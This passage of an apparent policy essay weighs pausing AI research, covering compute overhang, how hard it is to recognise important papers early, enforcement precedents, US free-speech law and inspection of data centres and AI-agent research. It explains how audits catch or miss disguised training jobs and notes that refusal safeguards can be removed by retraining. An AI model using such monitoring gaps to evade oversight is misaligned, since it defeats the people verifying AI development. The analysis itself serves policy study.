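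Examples may be scarce because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and students move to other fields, and suppliers improve their products more slowly when a major customer disappears. These reasons apply well to a long ban on AI research, but much less to a short freeze on training in which companies keep their researchers, still earn money from existing models and let agents search for better methods. Few past industries could keep a large research workforce productive while their main product was on hold, so the historical record is only mildly reassuring.

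### When delay is still worthwhile

Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Under a compute rule, a company could move chips back from customers to research. Under a waiting period, it would have a more capable model ready to use. A limit on pre-training loss creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies can keep using their improvements in post-training.

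They still think the extra time can outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards. Governments might also keep the limit in place or relax it gradually, which would prevent the sudden jump. In the one-year example, a regulator could divide the 24-fold jump into four steps of about 2.2-fold each and require tests between them. Even if AI returned to its old trend, people would have had a year to improve security, find ways to monitor AI agents and prepare for the next models.

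How useful that time is depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project modelled its compute minimums from the point at which AI fully automates coding, and found that most of the extra time came at relatively low levels of capability. This is because slowing research by a given factor adds more time to longer stages. If, hypothetically, an early stage of progress would normally take twelve months and a later, more dangerous stage one month, a rule that cuts research to a fifth of its normal speed would add 48 months to the early stage but only four to the later one. The group values extra time more at higher levels of capability. It also expects limits that begin before AI can automate coding to delay that milestone by more than they lengthen the dangerous period after it.

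*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that if dangerous AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff, because developers would have more chips to run AI researchers on when the takeoff began. Under the research-speed formula, if compute grows fourfold during a one-year ban on new methods, AI labour and experiment compute both quadruple, and research resumes nearly four times as fast as when it stopped.

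But research would have reached that speed without the ban too, so the ban still leaves methods less advanced than they would have been. It also changes how quickly developers then pass through each level of capability. Someone who mainly fears a sudden jump in capability could reasonably oppose a ban on methods while compute keeps growing, but support one combined with a limit on chips.

The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements, which could last for years and leave a great deal of compute idle or serving customers. It calls this compute "dry tinder" because the collapse of an agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff. Its plan for such an agreement therefore includes a mechanism it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

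Catch-up growth would therefore cancel the benefit of a limit only under fairly demanding conditions. The limit would have to end suddenly or fail, the stored methods would have to work at full scale with little further testing, and developers would need enough chips to use them immediately. Moving faster through dangerous levels of capability would also have to do more harm than the earlier delay did good. Theft of the methods is the most worrying way to meet the first condition, because the company that used them might never have agreed to the limit and could start training while the company that discovered them was still waiting.

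## Whether important results can be recognised in advance

A government that wants to restrict only the most dangerous algorithm research has to recognise it before anyone publishes it. Enforcing a compute cap doesn't require this foresight, because inspectors can count operations without knowing which idea they are used for.

### Small experiments that became central

The transformer began as a translation model, described by a Google team in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It relied entirely on attention, a way of weighing how much each word matters to the others, whereas earlier systems had combined attention with step-by-step reading. On a standard English-to-German test, the basic version scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The previous best system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4 with about 23 times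 as much training compute. The team also got good results when they used the transformer to analyse English grammar, and they planned to try it on images, audio and video.

A careful reviewer in 2017 could therefore have known that the transformer took little computing power to train, worked well and might be useful beyond translation, but not that much larger versions, trained mainly to predict the next token, would write software and prove theorems. A month earlier, a team at Facebook had published a rival translation model built from convolutions, a technique common in image recognition. It also avoided step-by-step reading, beat the older systems and translated about ten times faster than they did. A regulator who restricted both designs would have been right only about the transformer, and the two papers didn't clearly show that it would become the more important one.

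The mixture-of-experts design took much longer to become important. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained several small networks together with a "gating" network that chose among them. They wanted to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other during learning. They tested the design on distinguishing four vowel sounds spoken by 75 people. The mixture was about as accurate as an ordinary network and learned in roughly half as many passes through the data.

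Developers now use mixtures of experts to build a very large model and run only a small part of it for each token, which nobody could have tested in 1991. In 2017 Shazeer and other Google researchers built a mixture with up to 137 billion parameters. The transformer paper, published a few months later, listed a mixture-of-experts system among those the transformer had beaten at translation. Someone ranking ideas by those scores would have ranked the mixture below the transformer, but developers later combined the two designs in models such as DeepSeek-V3.

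A reviewer can sometimes judge an exact algorithm much better on paper. The discrete Fourier transform separates a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Each of the n outputs depends on all n inputs, so the direct method takes about n² multiplications. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which needs about n log n. For a signal of 1,024 samples, that is roughly 100 times less work, as IEEE's *Fft* explains. Anyone could have checked the saving on the day of publication. But equivalent ideas had appeared before 1965 and had far less effect. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked one out around 1805, long before there were computers to run it.

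### The Fourier transform in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that computes the transform in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Outside programmers soon enlarged the saving, and Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, pushed it a tiny bit further. They proved, with a Lean proof, that the work is at most

constant × n × (log n)^0.99698

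The exponent on the logarithm used to be 1. If the constant stays the same, the change lowers the result of the formula by about 0.8% for a signal of a million samples. It would halve the result only if the number of samples had about 2 × 10⁹⁹ digits.

However, the hidden constant does change, as Yao and Liu acknowledge, because the construction combines a basic circuit with itself 11,640 times. Some of its components may act along as many as 20¹¹⁶⁴⁰ dimensions of the data at once, and no computer could store an input with that many dimensions. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic on complex numbers, whereas real chips round their results. The October algorithm therefore doesn't change any practical computation.

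OpenAI's second result, on 24 November, was much stronger. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), in the standard linear-circuit model the transform can be computed in about n√(log n) operations, but no fewer. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, adds that the limit covers circuits that reuse calculations across several signals.

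For a signal of about a million samples, log n is about 20 in base two and its square root is about 4.5, so the new formula gives between a quarter and a fifth of the old value. That would be a useful speedup if the constants were similar, but if the new method's constant were 100 times larger, it would be faster only for signals longer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ samples. The model also ignores the time a chip spends moving data to and from memory, which strongly affects the speed of Fourier software. Engineers have no reason yet to replace their code. Even a practical improvement would probably matter more for medical scanners and mobile phones than for language models, which spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication.

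A regulator who understood all this would class both Fourier results as mathematics and leave them unrestricted. The MIRI draft would probably permit them too, since neither brings superintelligence closer. But a regulator who judged by the formulas could easily have raised a false alarm over another paper in the October release.

That paper reduced the exponent for multiplying matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's record long jump. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the textbook method takes about 10¹² multiplications, while the new method would take about 10⁹, going by the exponent alone. A thousandfold saving in the main operation of AI training would count as a dramatic reduction in compute. But a commentator in the same post says nobody has found a case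 where the method is faster in practice.

In November OpenAI proved that no exact method for multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 2.25. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that this doesn't change the speed of any practical computation. Nor does it assure a regulator that matrix multiplication can't get much faster, because the methods engineers use are nowhere near that limit, and AI training tolerates approximate answers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

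The November paper also contained an important result that OpenAI hadn't announced. To prove the limit on matrix multiplication, the model relied on a lower bound for a different problem, checking whether all the items in a list are different. It showed that the number of logic gates a circuit needs for this must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought such a bound since the early 1970s. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the preprint, and Zamir says it's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had realised its significance, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Zamir thinks it could matter more than the result in the title, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The bound poses no danger, but it shows that a company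 can publish a major discovery without recognising it, and a regulator would have had less reason than OpenAI to look for it.

Regulators would have struggled to read the papers in time. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and mathematicians will probably need years to establish exactly what the manuscripts achieve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Aaronson reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks working with other specialists to understand one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If each manuscript took a week, a single specialist would need almost 14 years to read them all. Some of the papers come with Lean checks, but these don't help a regulator work out how a result could be used.

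Experts who hear about a theorem can also misjudge what it means in practice. When an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one class of quantum speedup, which most specialists already doubted, and doesn't affect the best-known speedups. Domingos later posted a partial correction.

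Regulators cannot safely ignore theory. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method for multiplying n-digit numbers in about n log n log log n steps. Their formula looks no more practical than the later ones, but the method is now a "workhorse" of a standard software library, according to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019). Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* removed the log log n factor by converting the problem into Fourier transforms. Communications of the ACM reported that their algorithm is faster only for extremely large numbers, and quoted an expert who said it had reached "what people believe is the truth" about the speed of multiplication. OpenAI beat that speed in October. The size of a theoretical improvement is thus a poor guide to its practical value, and experts were wrong about which improvements were possible.

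### A rare event among thousands of papers

Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 AI papers, of which 20 will turn out to matter a great deal. The screen catches 90% of the important papers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

Important papers flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18

Other papers flagged: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499

Share of flags that are right: 18 ÷ 517 ≈ 3.5%

The screen flags about 28 harmless papers for every important one, even though it sounds accurate, because important papers are so rare. To make half of the flags correct while still catching 18 important papers, the regulator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.18%. The screen would still miss two important papers, either of which might matter as much as the one that introduced the transformer.

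A second review of the flagged papers could help a great deal if it made its mistakes independently of the first. With the same accuracy, it would keep 16 of the important papers and only 25 of the others, so about 39% of the remaining flags would be right. But a second group of experts would have much the same training and would probably share the first group's blind spots. More reviewers in 2017 wouldn't have made the transformer's later uses any easier to see. A larger experiment would have provided new information, but it would also have shown the developer how valuable the method was.

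Experimental claims can remain disputed even after a product appears. The Miami company Subquadratic says it has found a form of attention that doesn't need four times as much computation when the text doubles in length. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* quotes an engineer who called the company's model either "the biggest breakthrough since the transformer" or "the Theranos of AI", after the blood-testing firm that deceived its investors. A data company, Appen, confirmed near-perfect retrieval from texts of 6 million and 12 million tokens. But Subquadratic has conceded that it didn't train the model from scratch, and nobody has confirmed its central claim about computation. A regulator today would have to either restrict a method that may be ordinary or wait to see whether other companies can copy it.

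### How well experts and models predict success

The 90% and 5% in the example are invented, and studies of scientific foresight suggest they are optimistic.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined delayed recognition across 22 million papers in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. They imagined a straight line from the number of citations a paper received in its first year to the number in its best year. Their "beauty coefficient" adds up how far the paper fell below that line each year:

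B = Σ (citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ max(1, actual citations)

A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 scores zero. One that has no citations for five years and then gets 50 scores 0 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between neglected papers and ordinary ones, and long delays were not exceptional. Many of the papers with extreme delays became important in a different field from the one they were published in. Because the formula uses the year in which citations peaked, a regulator could use it to identify a neglected paper only after having missed it.

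Peer reviewers do somewhat better, mainly at finding weak papers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same tenth of the submissions, and the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Such reviewers might safely clear a lot of weak work, but they couldn't reliably tell a regulator which of the remaining papers to restrict. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's effect on AI capability, though the transformer paper had both many citations and a large effect.

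Predicting the results of experiments is also hard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed people and models two research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on past results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right 64.4% of the time on the language-processing ideas, 77% of the time over all 1,585 pairs, and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. OpenAI's o3, without such training, did no better than chance.

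*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes a study in which 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Once reviewers saw the results, their scores fell much further for the AI-generated ideas than for the human ones. A regulator who approved or banned proposals before anyone ran the experiments would have had to rely on the earlier, misleading scores.

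The best models now available are far stronger than the ones used in these experiments, and they might beat human reviewers by a wide margin. But companies could use the same predictor to choose their experiments, and they would have a stronger reason to improve it than a regulator would.

The 77% accuracy gives a rough estimate of how well the predictor would screen papers. This estimate assumes that the predictor's scores for important and unimportant papers follow bell curves of equal width, and that 77% is the chance that an important paper scores higher than an unimportant one. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the predictor would catch only five or six of the 20 important papers. To catch 18, it would have to flag about 59% of the unimportant ones.

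| Screen applied to 10,000 papers | Important papers flagged, out of 20 | Other papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an independent second review | 16 | 25 | 39% |
| Predictor with 77% accuracy on pairs, 5% false alarms | 5 or 6 | 499 | 1.1% |
| Predictor with 77% accuracy on pairs, 90% caught | 18 | about 5,900 | 0.3% |
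| Restrict every paper | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |

The conversion is generous in one respect, because Wen and colleagues asked which idea would do better on current benchmarks. The mixture-of-experts paper would have passed that kind of test in 1991, but the result would not have indicated how the idea would be used three decades later.

A study of 7.2 million computer science papers provides less direct evidence. In the discussion section of *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) state, without having tested it, that neither citation data nor peer review reliably shows which research will begin the next cycle of breakthroughs. They did measure reviewers' confidence in their own judgements, using 73,089 reviews from 45 venues. It fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. They suggest that a large number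 of newcomers have become reviewers and that conferences find it harder to match papers with real experts. Less confident reviewers aren't necessarily less accurate, but a regulator would have to recruit from the same pool to judge which results are important.

Lu and colleagues also found that researchers' attention has narrowed since the transformer appeared. They measured how unequally papers share the most distinctive keywords, where zero means complete equality. The figure had barely moved since 1990, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. They argue that each successful approach draws people away from the ideas its successor will need. If so, the next advance as important as the transformer may come from a neglected area where a regulator has few experts. A ban on mainstream deep learning might even send talented researchers into those areas. That is speculative, since the study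 can't be used to tell which neglected ideas will succeed.

### Rules that need less foresight

Restrictionists can reply that regulators could restrict a whole field, as the MIRI draft largely does for general-purpose AI methods, instead of judging papers one at a time. A rule covering all new neural network designs would have applied to both the transformer and the 1991 mixture of experts, whatever their inventors expected.

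But restricting AI as a whole would stop a huge amount of harmless research. AI now makes up more than 55% of computer science publications, by Lu and colleagues' count, and in the screening example, restricting everything stops 499 harmless papers for each important one. Some of the lost work would also have made AI safer, because safety and capability research overlap so much.

Choosing which field to restrict also takes foresight. For decades, most AI researchers dismissed neural networks. A regulator in the 1980s who asked leading experts which approach was dangerous might well have restricted programs built from hand-written logical rules and left neural networks unrestricted. The MIRI draft avoids this mistake by covering approaches other than deep learning, but this means it also covers more of ordinary computer science.

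An exemption for narrow applications, like the one in the MIRI draft, would reduce the damage. But an exemption based on a project's purpose would also have allowed the two papers that mattered most here, because translation and vowel recognition are narrow applications.

A safer exemption would depend on the method. Researchers could freely apply existing architectures and training procedures to new problems, but would need permission to introduce a new one. A hospital's project to read heart scans could go ahead, but if its engineers invented a better network, they would have to stop and report it. This rule could have brought the transformer under review, but it would also send every unusual design in medicine or climate science to a regulator, who would find nearly all of them harmless. It would also need a definition of "new", because many useful improvements are small adjustments to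 existing methods.

A third possibility is for regulators to wait until someone tests a method at scale. Few ideas get that far, so regulators would examine dozens of large training runs instead of thousands of papers and would have much better evidence. This suits methods whose advantage appears only at scale. Like Pachocki's limit on pre-training loss, it lets regulators respond to what a model can do without guessing what an idea might lead to.

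Monitoring only experiments above a compute threshold can delay the recognition of important results. The transformer's original experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, far below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10²². One of the first transformers to exceed it was the largest version of Google's T5, which used about 3.3 × 10²² operations and appeared in October 2019, more than two years after the transformer design became public. Regulators could shorten the delay by lowering the threshold, but they would have needed to lower it about 250-fold to cover the original experiments, and would then have had to inspect a great many ordinary projects.

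They could also require researchers to keep every new method secret until a large test had shown whether it was dangerous. That would prevent the two-year leak, but researchers everywhere would have to withhold harmless work while they waited for a test that most of them couldn't afford.

Recognising an important result late does much less damage when governments also control large computers. By late 2019 the transformer was too widely known for governments to suppress, but a ban on training runs above 10²² operations would still have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-3 the following year.

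## Whether limits on research can be enforced

Even if regulators knew which research mattered, they would still have to stop people from doing it. Governments and scientists have tried to restrict research in nuclear weapons, cryptography and hazardous biology.

### Earlier limits on research

| Research | What the limit covered | How it worked | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bomb designs and production of bomb material | US secrecy law, guarded sites, later international inspections | 1946 to today | Soviet test in 1949, but few countries have built a bomb |
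| Cryptography | Exports of encryption, including source code | US licences and pressure on authors | 1954 to 2000 | Weaker exported products, while public research flourished |
| Recombinant DNA | Some genetic engineering experiments | Voluntary pause, then safety guidelines | 1974 to 1975 | Most biologists complied, then resumed with safeguards |
| H5N1 bird flu | Experiments on spread between mammals | Voluntary pause | 2012 to 2013 | Work resumed after a year |
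| Gain-of-function research | Work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Pause in US federal funding | 2014 to 2017 | Funding resumed under a new review process |

Nuclear secrecy is the strictest of these limits. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as anyone works it out, even a private citizen. This delayed other countries by a few years at most. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Would-be bomb makers have had much more trouble obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, because producing either takes large plants that inspectors can find. Large AI training runs are similar in that they need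 scarce chips and conspicuous buildings, but a small experiment with a new architecture needs neither. Nuclear secrets are also fairly easy to recognise, whereas a dangerous training method may look like an ordinary one.

Cryptography is a closer match for algorithm research, because it needs only mathematics and ordinary computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon found a practical version, RSA. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned an engineering society that its conferences might violate export law, but the researchers presented their work anyway. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already found the general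 idea by 1970 and a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, but outsiders rediscovered the general idea within six years and RSA within four.

The export rules did lead American companies to sell products with weaker encryption abroad until the government lifted most of the controls in 2000. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old weak ciphers. Governments might likewise find it easier to keep better AI methods out of commercial products than to stop people from discovering them.

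The pauses in biology worked mainly because they were short and had a definite purpose, such as writing safety rules. Universities and funders could also penalise anyone who ignored them. The H5N1 researchers planned to stop for 60 days and extended the pause to a year. But Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA work during the 1974 pause. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites for about two decades, and the treaty it violated had no inspections. A voluntary pause among AI researchers could therefore gain some months, while a ban lasting decades would need much stronger checks.

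### The NSA and AI cryptography

In December 2026 news organisations reported another attempt to restrain cryptography research. The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and leave it to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

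The companies responded with a joint statement on 5 December. OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

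Reports conflict on whether the research stopped. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) says the companies' statement appeared to confirm that they were still running tests. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Reuters' account is more specific, and it is compatible with the statement, in which the companies defended this kind of testing in general but did not say it was continuing.

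Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering wider rules. Researchers would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would review major AI-assisted codebreaking discoveries, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the existing arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A Turkish summary of that article, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more extensively than the public knew and has sometimes slowed their development.

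Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume its discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers also strengthen their systems by trying to break them, so a pause could leave defenders less prepared while adversaries continue.

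Cryptographers already have ways to handle dangerous findings without a government ban. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a different set of results on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, reports that a group of respected specialists then assessed the work and found no practical threat to those standards.

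Goldwasser's argument is strong for cryptography because engineers can replace a weak cipher once they know it is weak. It applies less well to AI training methods. A government that learns of a much cheaper way to train powerful models can't change the world's computers to block the method, although the knowledge might help it decide which chips to monitor.

The NSA also had an easier task than a regulator of AI research would. It dealt with three companies and could recognise a dangerous result because the result weakened a known system. Information still leaked. According to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a man who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's other results posted the paper's title in scrambled form on 29 November, and people had decoded it by the next morning. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used encryption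 standard. Such a warning helps defenders but also gives rivals a good idea of where to look.

### Free-speech law in the United States

The First Amendment would be an obstacle to a US ban on publishing research. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

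The government was briefly more successful in 1979, when a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the explanation together from interviews and unclassified sources. The judge cited the danger of nuclear war. About six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can treat a private citizen's ideas as classified from the moment they are created.

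*Bernstein v. United States* is closer to algorithm research. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program with a paper explaining it, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech and later that year struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it accepted that national security might justify some restrictions.

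These cases make a ban on publishing AI methods legally doubtful but don't settle the question. The government could argue, as it did about the hydrogen bomb, that publication would cause enormous and irreversible harm. It would have more trouble showing that one paper on training would cause that harm, because someone would still have to build and misuse a model. A treaty wouldn't remove the problem, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements can't override constitutional rights. The ban on teaching and publishing certain research is therefore probably the part of the MIRI draft most vulnerable in American courts.

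The government has more freedom to limit conduct than speech. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a military draft card. It reasoned that a law may incidentally burden expression if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary. A cap on research compute fits this reasoning fairly well, because anyone could still describe a new architecture but nobody could train it on more than a set number of chips. A rule that allowed experiments on some architectures and banned others would be harder to defend, because officials would be choosing among ideas.

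The government can also limit research through funding and contracts. It can decline to fund certain experiments, as it did with gain-of-function research. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a CIA officer's agreement to let the agency review his writing. AI companies already have confidentiality agreements with their staff, so a company that accepts the NSA's request can keep its employees' results secret without any law against publishing mathematics.

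Requiring security clearances would be more disruptive. Yang notes that the government usually requires them for sensitive official projects and seldom uses them to control theoretical research. AI companies employ many foreign specialists, who would need exemptions or would have to leave the work to American colleagues. A Reuters source warned that a foreign cryptographer might make a discovery and then lose the right to look at it.

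### Checking people and computers

Inspectors could monitor both the people who do research and the chips they use. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, grade how ready various measures are:

| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking key researchers' locations and employers | High |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High |
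| Rules that forbid AI models from helping with algorithm research | High |
| Monitoring researchers' computers and activities | Medium |
| Auditors based inside companies | Medium |
| AI systems that audit AI development | Low |
| Monitoring built into chips | Low |

A high grade means only that no technological obstacle remains. Governments could track researchers with existing technology, for example, but many researchers would object, and knowing where people work doesn't reveal what they are thinking about.

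The MIRI draft proposes using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check on researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett adds that other countries might notice if a government recruited top researchers into a secret programme.

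Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Even a government with no secret AI project would have trouble proving that it had none. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that a determined state can hide far more people than an AI project would need. A member of the public who wanted to continue the research alone would be easier to deter, but also much less dangerous.

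Chips are easier to count. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from rival countries would have continuing access to large data centres, where they would use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what each job was for, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check the declarations. If inspectors still couldn't rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

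The number of repeated jobs determines how much cheating inspectors catch. Suppose they repeat a random 1% of jobs and always recognise a false declaration when they do. If a company disguises n jobs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Inspectors would have about a 10% chance of catching a project with 10 disguised jobs, and about a 95% chance with 300. They would probably catch a large project spread over hundreds of jobs but miss a few small experiments.

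Countries that distrust each other have agreed to inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor certain former missile factories for 13 years, weigh large vehicles leaving the sites and X-ray some of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Data centres would need closer inspection, because a method or a finished model can be sent out over a cable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that watching the perimeter wouldn't be enough. To protect secrets at sensitive sites, their draft would rely more on automated checks and less on foreign visitors.

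The main weakness of enforcement is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Many of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed far fewer than 100 chips. Inspectors could therefore stop a company from using an unapproved method in a large training run much more reliably than they could stop someone from inventing it.

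### When AI agents do the research

Automating research would shift the target of enforcement from people to computers. Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers become far less effective if AI agents can develop new methods. A laboratory might move its scientists to other work and appear to have stopped its research while thousands of agents continued it.

Some checks would become easier if AI agents did the research, because their work passes through computers that can record every step, while a human researcher can develop an idea without leaving any record. An auditor with complete logs could search them for experiments on training methods and wouldn't have to rely on an employee's memory or honesty.

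Research is hard to tell apart from permitted use. The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, and an agent that redesigns a training procedure uses the same chips as one that repairs a customer's software. Rerunning a job can confirm that the computation matched what was declared, but someone still has to read the text to know what the agent was doing, which could expose customers' private data. AI auditors might avoid this by reporting only violations, but Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of the technology for such auditors as low.

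Companies can also train their models to refuse to help with AI research, and a regulator could ask them to. OpenAI and Anthropic are doing something similar for attacks on cryptography. The safeguard would work fairly well at stopping customers who use a model through a company's servers. But the company itself could remove it, and so could anyone with a copy of the model's parameters and the skill to retrain the model.

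Recalling a capable research model would be even harder. The parameters of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training. According to Barnett, no one has solved the problem of proving to another country that every copy is gone.

### Chinese developers and American advances

The effect of a limit in one country also depends on what its rivals can discover or copy. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow them.

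The larger figure comes partly from a comparison of computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover about half of it by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies gain somewhat more in other ways, such as waiting to buy specialised training data until it becomes cheap.

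The conversion from compute to months is uncertain because it depends on how fast effective compute grows. If a 16-fold advantage is worth the time effective compute takes to grow 16-fold, a 13-month lead implies growth of about 13-fold a year. At the 24-fold a year in the earlier example of a one-year freeze, the same advantage would be worth about ten and a half months. The present gap is also hard to measure. ChinaTalk starts from a comparison of public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, so the true lead may be about two months longer.

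A much shorter estimate of the US lead is that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. One of Reuters' sources compared that estimate with Anthropic's pause in cryptography research, which had by then lasted almost two months. If Chinese researchers kept working at the same pace, a two-month pause would use up two-thirds of a 90-day lead, but less than a third of a seven-month lead. Neither figure measures progress in cryptography, where a Chinese team might already be ahead or far behind.

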